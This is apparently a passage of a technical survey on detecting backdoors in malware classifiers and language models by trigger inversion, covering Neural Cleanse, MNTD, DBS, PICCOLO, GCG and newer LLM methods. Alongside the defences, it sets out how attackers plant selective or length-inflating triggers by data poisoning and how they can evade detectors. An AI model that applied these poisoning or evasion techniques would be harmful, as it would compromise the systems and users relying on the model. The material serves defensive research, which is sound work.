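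The drop between Android apps and network traffic fits the idea that fixed, meaningful features make the investigator's job easier, but it is poor evidence because the models changed as well as the inputs. The Android classifiers were simple feedforward networks, whereas the traffic classifiers were ResNets, which are much deeper and were designed for images. ICSI's team found that its detector generally got worse as models grew, since a large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes in its weights. The drop could therefore be due to the larger models rather than the features.

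The evaluators wanted the Android round to be difficult, so they also tested detectors themselves. The best existing method they tried, a classifier that works from the models' gradients, scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against backdoors made with the greedy method of Severi and colleagues. This is plausibly because such a backdoor only exaggerates something the clean model already does, which leaves the gradients looking fairly normal. SRI's 0.99 is for the whole round, so it doesn't show how well the program did on this hardest attack.

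### Two labels are too few for an outlier

Neural Cleanse flags a pattern as suspicious by comparing it with the patterns for the other labels, and Wang and colleagues assume that most labels are clean. A malware classifier has only two labels, "benign" and "malicious", and Yang and colleagues found that they couldn't run the outlier test on two classes. No adjustment of the search would have helped, because the test measures how far each value is from the median, and two values are always equally far from theirs.

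Let the two recovered patterns have sizes $a$ and $b$. The median is $(a+b)/2$, and both sizes lie $|a-b|/2$ away from it. The median of those two distances is again $|a-b|/2$. Both labels therefore have an anomaly index of

$$\frac{|a-b|/2}{1.4826 \times |a-b|/2} = \frac{1}{1.4826} \approx 0.67,$$

whatever the sizes are. A pattern of one feature next to a pattern of 10,000 gets the same index as 20 next to 21, and neither can ever reach the threshold of 2.

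Comparing the two sizes directly is no better, because one label may naturally need a smaller pattern than the other. Adding one or two things that only malware does may easily make a harmless file look malicious, while the reverse may be hard. An investigator therefore needs to know how large the pattern for "benign" would be in a model without a backdoor. This requires training or obtaining clean classifiers for the same task, inverting each one, and checking whether the suspect model's pattern is smaller than theirs. TrojAI's teams had such classifiers because the evaluators provided them. A company that has downloaded a single classifier, or trained its own on data it no longer trusts, may have none.

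### A backdoor for one malware family

Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger works on every input. Yang and colleagues built an attack to violate this assumption. They reasoned that malware writers have no interest in protecting anyone else's malware. A backdoor that lets through all malware with the trigger also changes the classifier more than the attacker needs and is easier to detect. They therefore designed a trigger that works only in combination with traits that the attacker's own files already share.

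To find such a trigger, the attacker minimises

$$\lambda_1 \ell_1 + \lambda_2 \ell_2 + \lambda_3 \ell_3 + \lambda_4 |m|.$$

The loss $\ell_1$ is small when the model classifies the attacker's own malware as benign once it carries the trigger. The loss $\ell_2$ is small when the model still classifies all other malware as malicious with the same trigger, and $\ell_3$ is small when harmless files stay benign. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 5 and both $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to 1, since letting some of other people's malware through does the attacker little harm. The losses depend on a poisoned model, which in turn depends on the trigger, so the attacker alternates between improving the trigger and improving a local copy of the model. At the end, the attacker discards the copy and plants the trigger by clean-label poisoning.

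Yang and colleagues tested this on about 150,000 Android apps. Their classifier was a neural network that read 10,000 Boolean features, and poisoned apps made up 0.1% of its training set. They ran the adapted Neural Cleanse on clean and backdoored versions of the classifier for three malware families. The table shows the results for the target label "benign". The two middle columns give the share of malware with the planted trigger that got past the classifier.

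| Protected family | Features in planted trigger | Family's own malware let through | Other malware let through | Features recovered from clean model | Features recovered from backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 20 | 98% | 23% | 21 | 28 |
| Leadbolt | 18 | 93% | 9% | 21 | 20 |
| Tencentprotect | 23 | 95% | 50% | 21 | 22 |

If Neural Cleanse worked here, the numbers in the last column would be clearly smaller than those in the column before it. Leadbolt's is smaller by only one feature, and the other two are larger. The researchers found patterns of only 6 to 8 features that make files look malicious, so the label the attacker had actually targeted had the larger pattern.

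All the recovered patterns worked more than 99% of the time. The planted triggers worked far less often on malware outside their families, so the search found something other than the planted trigger alone in the backdoored models. It would have rejected that trigger, because a candidate that gets only 9% of ordinary malware past the model has a very high loss, even if it is exactly what the attacker used. The problem is the score, so a more thorough search would have rejected the planted trigger more reliably.

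Yang and colleagues tested two other defences on an ordinary backdoor, which works for all malware, before testing them on the selective one, but they report Neural Cleanse results only for the selective one. It is quite possible that Neural Cleanse would have failed on the ordinary backdoor too, since even a clean model yields a working pattern of 21 features. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the failure is due to the jigsaw design.

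An obvious fix is to run the search on one malware family at a time. The dataset has 400 families, and 400 searches on a small network are feasible. Yang and colleagues mention this idea but doubt it for two reasons. The attacker can split a family into smaller groups and give each its own backdoor. The attacker can also leave variants that security companies already know unprotected and protect only future ones, so that the investigator has no samples of the files that matter. Even without these tactics, some of the 400 searches on small groups of similar files would find small patterns by chance.

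The attack also makes "the planted trigger" ambiguous. To build a trigger into a real app, the researchers transplanted code from harmless apps, which brought other features along. In one example, the attacker wanted seven features: a camera screen, three web addresses and three calls to system functions. The transplanted code added 24 more, so the poisoned apps shared 31 features. An investigator who recovered only the seven intended features would have found the trigger the attacker designed, but less than a quarter of the shared features the classifier was trained on.

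### Small triggers in clean models

Twenty-one features were enough to fool a clean classifier, so the problem is not limited to the jigsaw attack. Yang and colleagues suspect that some combinations of features look harmless enough to outweigh the evidence of malware, whether or not the classifier was poisoned. The web addresses in the numerical example had this effect. Any classifier that has learned what harmless files look like will have such combinations, and a search for the smallest pattern that fools it will find them.

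The same thing happens with images. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows Neural Cleanse producing a pattern with a near-perfect success rate for a class that nobody had poisoned. In a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the "trigger" for the class "airplane" resembled an actual aeroplane. A person can see the mistake in that picture, but twenty-one entries from an Android manifest and code are much harder to judge by eye.

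TrojAI's teams ran into these natural triggers early on, and Reese and colleagues describe a filter for them called Ex-Ray. Given a candidate trigger that makes a model classify samples of class V as class T, Ex-Ray finds the neurons through which the trigger acts. It then uses clean samples to find the neurons that account for the ordinary difference between V and T. If the two groups overlap heavily, the trigger only reproduces ordinary features of class T, and Ex-Ray rejects it. On image classifiers, adding this filter to Neural Cleanse improved its overall accuracy by 25%.

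For malware, such a filter might well dismiss the planted trigger. The greedy method of Severi and colleagues builds triggers from values typical of harmless files, so these triggers would probably act through the same neurons that separate harmless files from malware in general, and a filter like Ex-Ray would mistake them for natural ones. Nobody seems to have tested this. If it is true, an attacker could hide a trigger from the filter by using typical values instead of odd ones, which stand out in the training data.

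### Defences that do without the trigger

There is very little published evidence that anyone has recovered an exact trigger from a malware classifier. A convincing demonstration would list the planted features and values next to the recovered ones and count the matches. TrojAI's chapter on inversion has no such comparison for malware. Yang and colleagues report how many features they recovered but not which ones, so the overlap is unknown even for Leadbolt, which had 18 planted features and 20 recovered ones.

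Most defences for malware classifiers do not try to recover the trigger. Severi and colleagues tested their attack against methods that look for poisoned files as outliers in the training data, and it withstood several of them. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that eight existing defences did little against a malware backdoor they had designed.

MNTD, a detector that learns from examples, performed best in Yang and colleagues' tests. The defender trains thousands of small models, gives half of them backdoors with random triggers, and records every model's outputs on a fixed set of queries. A second classifier learns to tell the two groups apart from these outputs, and the defender then runs the same queries on the suspect model. MNTD needs only a model's outputs, so it works on decision trees. Yang and colleagues used 2,304 clean and 2,304 backdoored small models to examine tree ensembles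 trained on EMBER, which they had poisoned with the greedy method. MNTD reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.92. The defender had an advantage in this test, because MNTD was given the list of 35 features that an attacker could modify. The attack was also heavier than most, with 4% of the training data poisoned.

On the Android classifier, MNTD scored 0.96 against an ordinary backdoor and between 0.52 and 0.55 against the selective one. Giving MNTD the exact list of 2,171 features that the attacker could build into real apps made no difference. STRIP inspects individual files. It mixes the features of a suspicious file with those of many clean files and checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same, as it should if a trigger determines it. STRIP scored 0.80 against the ordinary backdoor and slightly below 0.5 against the selective one.

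More recent work tries to repair the classifier directly. PBP, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, fine-tunes a neural network that may have a backdoor on a small amount of clean data, so that its internal activations return to a normal range. The defender never learns what the trigger was, so the repair doesn't help find the poisoned files in the training set or the malware that already got through.

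## Why token sequences are harder to search

There are far too many possible text triggers to test one by one. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000 one-token triggers, 32,000² two-token triggers, and so on. The table again assumes 100 tests per second, which is optimistic for a chatbot because each test requires running a large model on many prompts.

| Tokens in trigger | Possible strings | Time to test them all |
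|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 4 months |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 10,000 years |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10²² | 10¹³ years |
| 9 | 3.5 × 10⁴⁰ | 10³¹ years |
| 15 | 3.8 × 10⁶⁷ | 10⁵⁸ years |

Feature vectors also have too many possible triggers to check one by one. The 135 PDF features allow 2¹³⁵ masks, which is about 10¹⁸ times the number of five-token strings and roughly the number of nine-token strings. For the Android network that Yang and colleagues attacked, the number of possible masks has more than 3,000 digits, yet a gradient search still found small patterns that made the network misclassify samples.

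Text is harder to search mainly because an investigator who tests one string learns little about which string to try next. The number of candidates can't explain the difference.

### What a feature vector has and text lacks

A feature such as the number of web addresses has a scale. If raising it from 5 to 10 makes a file look slightly more harmless, raising it to 20 will probably help more. Token numbers have no scale, and tokens 6,000 and 6,001 may have nothing in common. Neither boolean features nor tokens have halfway values, but a search can round a boolean in only two ways, while rounding to a token means choosing among 32,000 points scattered through a mostly empty space of thousands of dimensions. Reese and colleagues note that trigger inversion on images benefited from gradients that reach the pixels. In a language model, the gradient stops at the embeddings because the model looks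 up each token's embedding in a table.

The effect of a token also depends on the tokens around it. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) examined a text classifier whose planted trigger was "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from it worked well. The three words "discern belief commentator" did, but a greedy search would miss them because it starts with the best single word, which is not "discern". Some malware backdoors may also need several features at once, but a set of features has no order. Seven words can be arranged in 5,040 orders, and a classifier may respond to only some of them.

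A text trigger may also work only in certain positions, a problem that feature vectors don't have. Some triggers in TrojAI's text rounds worked only in a particular half of the input, so an investigator could test the right words in the wrong place and see no effect.

The length of a text trigger is usually unknown. A feature vector has a fixed number of positions, so one mask covers triggers of every size, and the penalty can shrink a large mask gradually. A token can't be partly removed, so the investigator has to choose a number of tokens in advance and repeat the search for other lengths. Choosing a generous length doesn't solve this. Liu and colleagues point out that a long enough string of words can easily make even a clean sentiment classifier give every review the same label.

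Attackers usually choose words as triggers, but a model may split a word into several tokens, and a search over tokens has to find all of them in the right order. BERT, a language model that many text classifiers build on, splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity". *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which builds up triggers token by token without gradients, describes a model with an odder split, "deficiency" into "de" and "eficiency". The second fragment ranked highly in the search for a "positive" trigger, apparently because it resembles a misspelling of "efficiency".

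Several token sequences can also spell the same text. For example, a search might return "imm" followed by "ensity". Typed as text, these tokens form "immensity", which BERT's tokenizer splits differently, so the model never receives the sequence that the search tested. The same problem occurs with malware when a search returns a feature trigger that no one can build into a file.

Size was already a poor guide for Android apps, and a penalty on it is of very little use in text. Five-token strings are all the same size, whether an attacker planted them or a customer wrote them in a review, and a single cheerful word is shorter than a planted phrase. A penalty on unnatural wording wouldn't reliably help either. TrojAI's evaluators used both meaningless combinations of words and common idioms as triggers, so a search that favoured either kind would tend to miss the other.

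The planted string may not even have the lowest loss. In a 2023 contest, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each language model, each of which produced a known piece of text. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, started searches from the planted triggers themselves. In one model, only about 33% of these searches stayed at the planted trigger. The rest moved to strings that made the known text more likely.

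### Mixing tokens so that a search can follow the gradient

One workaround replaces each unknown token with a weighted mix of the whole vocabulary. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, do this in a method called DBS. In slightly different letters, their formula for the weights, known as a softmax with temperature, and the resulting mix are

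$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/\tau)}, \qquad e = \sum_j \alpha_j e_j.$$

Here $e_j$ is the embedding of token $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is its share of the mix. The search can set each $w_j$ to any number, and the formula turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. The model receives the mixed embedding $e$ in place of a single token's embedding. Its loss changes smoothly with every $w_j$, so the search can follow the gradient, much as it did with a mask that allowed values between 0 and 1.

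The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the shares spread. For a vocabulary of three tokens with $w$ equal to 2, 1 and 0, the shares are 40%, 33% and 27% at a temperature of 5. At 1, they are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.2, the leading token has more than 99%, so the mix is almost a real token.

The best mix may not match any token. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with "table" at (2, 0) and "Tuesday" at (0, 2), and suppose the model answered "positive" whenever both numbers were above 0.8. Neither word would produce that answer, but an equal mix of the two, (1, 1), would. The search would succeed completely with this mix, but rounding it to either word would lose the "positive" answer.

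A mix of token embeddings can reach a lower loss than any single token, which couldn't happen if the loss were a linear function of the embedding. Neural networks aren't linear, and Shen and colleagues point out that they are trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, so their behaviour between those embeddings is largely undefined. In one test by Liu and colleagues, an optimised embedding made a classifier mislabel all 20 sample sentences, while the closest word, "lankan", worked on only a quarter of them. Shen and colleagues found that mixes could also reach extremely small losses on a clean classifier, which makes the loss useless for telling clean models from backdoored ones.

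Starting at a low temperature avoids these mixes but tends to trap the search, because the gradient for $w_j$ is proportional to the share $\alpha_j$. Once a wrong token makes up nearly the whole mix, the right token has almost no share and therefore almost no gradient, however much it would lower the loss.

DBS therefore starts at a higher temperature and halves it whenever the loss is below a set bound. If the loss stays above the bound, DBS multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the $w_j$. It accepts a result only when every position has settled on one token and the loss is still small. Shen and colleagues argue that this works because a planted trigger must have a very small loss, so an investigator can recognise a dead end, which isn't possible in most optimisation problems.

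An attacker can weaken this assumption by planting a less reliable backdoor. Shen and colleagues tested this by training backdoors only until their loss fell to a chosen floor. With a floor of 0.5, DBS still classified 80% to 85% of the models correctly, and the triggers worked 79% to 85% of the time. With a floor of 1, DBS classified only 55% to 65% correctly, but the triggers worked about half the time or less, which is a serious drawback for an attacker who needs the trigger to work on demand.

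### Mixing whole words

PICCOLO mixes words instead of tokens. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the planted trigger was "immensity", which splits into the tokens "im", "men" and "sity". GBDA, an earlier method that mixes tokens, chose each token separately and returned "im", "van" and "duty". These don't form a word, and they worked on 70% of the samples, compared with 100% for the planted trigger. PICCOLO gives a weight to each of 7,000 common words and converts each word into its tokens, so the three pieces of "immensity" gain or lose weight together. In this case it recovered the planted word.

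PICCOLO replaces the softmax with a different function that keeps each weight between 0 and 1, and it rescales the weights to add up to 1 only every 30 steps. Liu and colleagues found that rescaling at every step stopped the real trigger words from standing out. PICCOLO correctly classified 91% of one set of test models, but this fell to 82% when the researchers made it mix tokens and to 78% when they put the softmax back.

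The list of words makes the search easier but excludes triggers that are not on it. When Liu and colleagues planted triggers from outside the 7,000 words, PICCOLO detected only 58% of the backdoored models. Extending the list to 14,000 words, which included those triggers, raised the detection rate to 83%. They could not go beyond 21,000 words because their graphics processors did not have enough memory.

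Once PICCOLO has a list of likely trigger words, it tests them alone and in pairs, and flags the classifier if any word or pair works on more than 90% of the samples. If none does, it measures how sensitive the classifier is to each word. It trains a small linear model to detect whether the word is present in a sentence from the classifier's internal summary of that sentence, then compares the model's weights with how much each number in the summary influences the output. A close match means that the classifier bases its output on much the same information that reveals the word's presence.

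In the classifier with the seven-word trigger, the word "belief" scored 193 on this match, above the threshold of 170. Scores in a clean classifier reached at most 119. Without this check, PICCOLO's accuracy on the same test models fell from 91% to 77%. Much of its detection accuracy therefore came from a check that doesn't require a working trigger.

### Ranking swaps with a gradient

The other workaround keeps real tokens throughout and uses the gradient to choose which one to replace. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed the best-known version, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), to find strings that make ordinary chatbots comply with harmful requests. To estimate what happens when token $b$ replaces token $a$ at position $i$, it uses

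$$L(b) - L(a) \approx g_i \cdot (e_b - e_a),$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all positions at once. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate to work out how much each token of an answer contributes to its reward. Zou and colleagues write the formula in a slightly different form, which ranks the tokens at each position in the same order.

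A trigger of 15 tokens allows about 480,000 single swaps, and testing them all at 100 per second would take 80 minutes for each step of the search. GCG instead keeps the tokens with the lowest estimated loss at each position and draws a random batch of swaps from this pool. It measures the true loss for each swap in the batch, applies the one with the lowest loss, and repeats. With a batch of 512, a step would take about five seconds.

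According to *ADAPT* (2026), GCG assumes that the gradient for a token predicts how swapping it in will change the loss. This is reasonable for small changes, but a swap replaces a whole embedding with another that may be far away. For example, suppose that each embedding is a single number $e$, the current token is at 0, and the loss is $(e-1)^2$. The current loss is 1 and the gradient is −2, so the predicted effect of swapping in a token at 3 is to lower the loss by 6, but the swap actually raises the loss to 4.

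| Embedding of new token | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +2 | +3 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | −8 | +8 |

The best swap is the token at 1, which brings the loss down to 0. The estimate ranks the token at 4 first, although that token is the worst of the four. The error in this example is the square of the distance between the old token and the new one, so it grows quickly with the size of the jump. This error affects a search over masks less, because the search can move part of the way and recalculate the gradient.

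Backdoors can make the estimate even less useful. If a model responds only to a complete phrase, one correct word may hardly affect the loss while the other words are still wrong, so the gradient barely favors it. Shen and colleagues observed this kind of difficulty with UAT, an older method that picks new tokens directly from such estimates. On a backdoored model, its loss jumped up and down instead of falling. GCG measures the true loss to guard against bad swaps, but it can't choose a good token if the estimate left it out of the pool.

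GCG nevertheless worked much better on chatbots than earlier methods. In one test by Zou and colleagues, it made the chatbot Vicuna produce the exact target text in 88 of 100 cases. AutoPrompt, which uses the same estimate but considers only one position per step, succeeded in 25, and GBDA in none. Nobody had planted a backdoor in Vicuna, and any string that worked counted as a success, so the test does not show that GCG can find planted triggers.

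The estimate is sometimes surprisingly good. When Straznickas and colleagues searched for a string that would produce one of the contest's known texts, they sometimes started from the trigger planted for a different text. This was often much faster than starting from random tokens, and in some cases GCG needed only one to three steps. They suspect that training had connected the planted triggers inside the model, but didn't establish how.

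### Results on text classifiers

TrojAI held five rounds on text classifiers between March 2021 and January 2022. The table shows the ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion for two teams: the Purdue University group that developed PICCOLO and DBS, and a team at Indiana University Bloomington.

| Round | Task | Purdue | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | judging whether reviews are positive | 0.94 | 0.95 |
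| April 2021 | the same | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| May 2021 | labelling names of people, places and so on | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| September 2021 | finding the answer to a question in a passage | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| January 2022 | all three tasks | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The best scores range from 0.92 to 0.95. In the four preceding rounds, which used image classifiers, the best inversion scores were 0.91 to 0.93, so detection was not visibly worse on text than on images. This comparison is rough because the models and methods were different.

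The March 2021 scores are the least informative. Liu and colleagues report that many of the triggers in the hidden models also appeared in the models that teams had received with the answers. A program could therefore do well by learning to recognise those triggers, and Purdue's own entry in that round included a trained classifier. As in the malware rounds, detection didn't require finding a trigger. In a later question-answering round, a detector that used only the models' weights scored 0.97.

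Liu and colleagues checked where PICCOLO ranked the words of the planted triggers in 24 backdoored sentiment classifiers. It placed at least one trigger word among the top 20 of 7,000 candidates in 21 of the classifiers, while GBDA did so in 6. Finding one word is well short of recovering the whole phrase, but it is direct evidence that the search was responding to the planted trigger.

Shen and colleagues ran DBS on almost 1,600 TrojAI models, with 20 clean samples for each. It correctly classified 95% of the test models for sentiment, 92% for named-entity recognition and 91% for question answering, compared with 85%, 90% and 78% for UAT. DBS took between three and ten minutes per model. For 60 of the backdoored models, they also used the recovered triggers to train the backdoor away. On average, the planted triggers worked at least 95% of the time before this training and less than 10%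 of the time afterwards. The recovered triggers must have been close enough to the planted ones for the repair to carry over, but Shen and colleagues don't report how many matched exactly.

Both methods also detected some backdoors whose trigger isn't a fixed string. In the Hidden Killer attack, the trigger is a sentence structure, such as an opening clause that begins with "when you". DBS classified 95% of the models in that test correctly, and PICCOLO at least 90%. Liu and colleagues explain that phrases like "when you" appear much more often in the poisoned training sentences than in the clean ones, so the classifier learns to react to those words. DBS was somewhat less accurate, at 88%, on an attack that trains the model to respond only when every word of the trigger is present.

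These results show that an investigator can search free text fairly well when the model's output is a choice from a short list. A sentiment classifier has two labels, so two searches cover every possible target. One run of the model gives the probability of the target label, which can rise slightly when a candidate trigger is only partly right. Labelling names and finding answers in a passage are more complicated, but their possible outputs are still limited and known in advance.

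A chatbot's answer is much harder to turn into a score. Straznickas and colleagues explain that deciding whether an answer is harmful takes many tokens, and that a gradient can't pass back to the prompt through an answer of more than one generated token. A score that only records whether the chatbot complied also doesn't show whether the search is getting closer. GCG gets around this by searching for prompts that make a fixed opening likely, such as "Sure, here is", because the probability of that opening is easy to calculate. But in the contest's tests on a safety-trained Llama-2, the model sometimes began with the target phrase and then refused anyway.

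## Text triggers when the behaviour to look for is known

Many language models do narrower jobs than a chatbot, such as classifying reviews as positive or negative or writing short summaries. Because their jobs are narrow, an investigator can guess what a backdoor would do, such as make the model label bad reviews positive. The investigator can then measure how far each candidate trigger shifts the output in that direction.

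In three papers from September 2025 to October 2026, researchers at Pennsylvania State University recovered planted phrases in this setting. All three papers use the same greedy search, which needs no gradients.

### Growing a trigger one token at a time

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* introduced the method under the name BABI. The investigator needs the suspect model and a few clean examples of each class, in this case 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews. To look for a trigger that turns negative reviews positive, Li and colleagues go through these steps:

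1. They discard obviously positive or negative tokens, using the language model as it was before anyone fine-tuned it on reviews. This removes about 3,000 tokens for each class.
2. They insert each remaining token into the negative reviews, score it, and keep the 20 best.
3. They extend each of the 20 with every other token, in different orders, and keep the 20 best pairs. They then extend the pairs to triples in the same way.
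4. They take the five best triples and measure what share of negative reviews these turn positive, and how confident the model is in those wrong answers. They flag the model if both numbers are unusually high compared with the opposite class.

The score for a candidate $z$ and a target class $t$, where lower is better, is

$$L_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z).$$

The margin $M_t(z)$ is the probability of "negative" minus the probability of "positive", averaged over the negative reviews with $z$ inserted. If a token raises the average probability of "positive" from 0.1 to 0.3, the margin falls from 0.8 to 0.4 even if no predicted label changes, so the margin can be used to detect a partly correct trigger.

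The penalty $K_t(z)$ counts against words that merely resemble the target class. It uses cosine similarity to compare the model's internal activations for the candidate alone with those for real positive reviews. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A word like "superb" should get a high penalty, even if the first step missed it.

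The table compares this search with full enumeration when the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens and the search tries each new token at every position in the sequence.

| Tokens in trigger | Possible sequences | Sequences the greedy search tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 9.0 × 10⁸ | 1.2 million |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 1.8 million |

At 100 tests per second, the greedy search takes about 8 hours for all three rounds, while testing every triple would take about 8,600 years. Extending the search to seven-token triggers would take only 16 million tests in total, or two days.

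Li and colleagues tried BABI on ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, a language model with 80 million parameters. Five were clean and five had a backdoor with the trigger "Tell me seriously." The token "seriously" was among the five best single tokens for every backdoored model. The paper lists the best token triples for two of these models, and the planted phrase ranked first for one and second for the other, behind "Overall some treat".

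The last step separated the backdoored models from the clean ones. Li and colleagues count this as 20 correct decisions because they check both classes in each model. But they compare the classes by subtracting one from the other, so the result for "negative" is always the result for "positive" with the sign reversed. The evidence comes from only ten small models and one phrase.

### Penalising the direction of the change

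BABI's list of discarded tokens is a weak point. An investigator who has only the suspect model can't check how the original model responded to each word, and the suspect model is an unreliable substitute. One backdoored model gave "positive" a probability of at least 0.98 for "seriously" on its own, so BABI would probably have discarded the trigger if its list had been based on that model.

In *CSO-LLM*, Li and colleagues therefore dropped the list and improved the penalty. They adapted an idea from *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), which suppresses the ordinary features of a class while searching for a backdoor that targets it. The new penalty compares the change in activations that a candidate causes in a negative review with the change from that review to a real positive one.

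Suppose the activations were just two numbers, with a negative review at (0, 0) and positive reviews around (4, 0). Adding "magnificent" might move the negative review to (3, 1), almost directly towards the positive reviews (cosine similarity 0.95). The planted trigger might move it to (−1, 3), with a similarity of −0.32. Both could make the model answer "positive", but only "magnificent" does so by moving the review's activations closer to those of positive reviews.

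In the model where "Effective" had ranked first and "seriously" 830th, the new penalty moved "Effective" to 2,354th and "seriously" to second. Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 50 here, so a difference of 0.04 in cosine similarity affects the score as much as the largest possible difference in margin, which is 2. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the trigger changing the activations in an unusual direction. The exact ranks are a little doubtful, because "Infectious" ranks 554th and "Handy" 860th, even though "Infectious" is worse on both parts of the score.

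The search now adds tokens until the score improves by less than 5%, instead of using a fixed length. To choose $\lambda$ and the layer whose activations the search compares, the investigator makes copies of the suspect model, plants a known backdoor in some of them, and uses the settings that work best on these copies. This method does not need clean models, which the outlier test for malware classifiers would have required.

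An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that resembles the target class. Li and colleagues tested two such triggers, and CSO-LLM's search still detected all ten models with the trigger "magnificent", but none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". However, other positive words also worked as triggers in the "fabulous magnificent" models, with a median attack success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models that had "Tell me seriously" as their trigger. Customers could therefore set off the backdoor by praising something, which an attacker may not want.

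### What the recovery counts measure

*CSO-LLM* reports recovery for a one-token trigger, "mb", and a three-token trigger, "Tell me seriously". The table shows the results for FLAN-T5-small on film reviews at the higher of two poisoning rates. The attacker either left the labels of the poisoned reviews correct or changed them to "positive".

| Method | Three tokens, labels correct | Three tokens, labels changed | One token, labels correct | One token, labels changed |
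|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 27/30 | 30/30 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Same search without the penalty | 1/30 | 1/30 | 0/10 | 1/10 |
| UAT | 11/30 | 8/30 | 5/10 | 8/10 |
| PICCOLO | 5/30 | 2/30 | not tested | not tested |
| DBS | 3/30 | 2/30 | 2/10 | 0/10 |
| GBDA | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 |

Each column covers ten backdoored models, so 30 is the number of planted tokens, not phrases. A result of 27 out of 30 means the search recovered the whole phrase in seven to nine of the ten models, depending on how the three missing tokens were spread. Token order and extra tokens don't affect the count, and it doesn't measure whether the recovered trigger works.

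CSO-LLM recovered 22 to 30 of the 30 tokens across two tasks (reviews and question topics) and four models with up to 4 billion parameters. This can't be luck, because a random triple has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing "seriously". The comparison with the other methods is less certain, because Li and colleagues adapted those methods to models they weren't designed for and left out GCG. The published figures for CSO-LLM and for the search without the penalty are also identical for Qwen3-4B on both tasks, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

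CSO-LLM's search took 1,400 minutes for one 600-million-parameter model on a single graphics processor, compared with 8 minutes for DBS. A faster version searches over embeddings instead of tokens and takes 20 minutes, but it detects backdoors without returning a readable trigger.

Knowing the target behaviour doesn't guarantee recovery. In the 2023 trojan detection contest, teams knew the exact text that each trigger produced. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), the organisers measured recall by the overlap in wording between the submitted triggers and the planted ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reached a recall of about 0.17 on the contest's models, while random guesses scored 0.14 because short fragments match by chance.

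### Backdoors that lengthen answers

The output can be free text instead of a label. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor that makes a model write long summaries when the user has asked for short ones. The summaries are accurate and providers often charge by the token, so the user may notice only a higher bill.

Li and colleagues backdoored four models with up to 12 billion parameters by poisoning 2% of the training examples that asked for a brief summary. They added a trigger to each poisoned request and paired it with a long summary. With the trigger, summaries of legal cases became 6.2 to 7.3 times as long, and summaries of news articles 1.6 to 2.3 times as long.

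To search for the trigger, the investigator lets the model write its summaries and counts the tokens. The number of tokens beyond the length of a normal short summary replaces the margin in the score. Gradients can't pass back through generated text, but the greedy search needs only the count. The penalty now applies to candidates that change the activations in the same direction as an explicit request for a long summary.

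Without the penalty, the best single tokens for one backdoored model were words like "Expanded", "extensively" and "Detailed", which also lengthen the answers of clean models. The penalty raised "seriously" from 150th to 7th, which put it among the ten tokens that the search kept. But the signal was weak. "Seriously" added 221 tokens to the average summary, while "table", which ranked 3,479th by length, added 200.

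| Planted trigger | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "seriously" (1 token) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| "Tell me seriously" (3 tokens) | 24 to 30 of 30 | 7 to 19 of 30 |
| "Briefly" (2 tokens) | 14 to 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The ranges cover the four models and, for the first two triggers, both kinds of text. The numbers again count tokens over ten backdoored models, so a result of 24 out of 30 could mean that the search recovered the whole phrase in anywhere from four to eight models.

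"Briefly" is an unusual trigger because its meaning is the opposite of the behaviour it causes. In the poisoned examples, it replaced the word "Tersely" in the instruction, and synonyms of "briefly" then also triggered the backdoor. An honest user could easily set it off by accident.

Without the penalty, the search flagged every backdoored model, but also 7 to 10 of every 10 clean ones. With the penalty, it flagged 8 to 10 of the backdoored models and 0 to 3 of the clean ones. Li and colleagues then retrained each backdoored model to give normal answers when the trigger recovered from it was present. Afterwards, the planted trigger lengthened summaries by at most 13.5%. The recovered triggers were therefore close enough to the planted ones to be useful, even where some tokens were wrong.

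### Letting a language model propose triggers

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the search over tokens with suggestions from a chatbot, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The defender has the poisoned training data, in which 20% of the examples carry the trigger, but doesn't know which ones.

The defender first trains a classifier on this data and identifies the likely target label from the examples on which the classifier's confidence changed most early in training. The chatbot reads examples with that label and describes a pattern that might be the trigger. It then rewrites other examples to include the pattern, and the defender reports how strongly the classifier now predicts the target label. The chatbot revises its instructions to itself and tries again, without any change to its weights.

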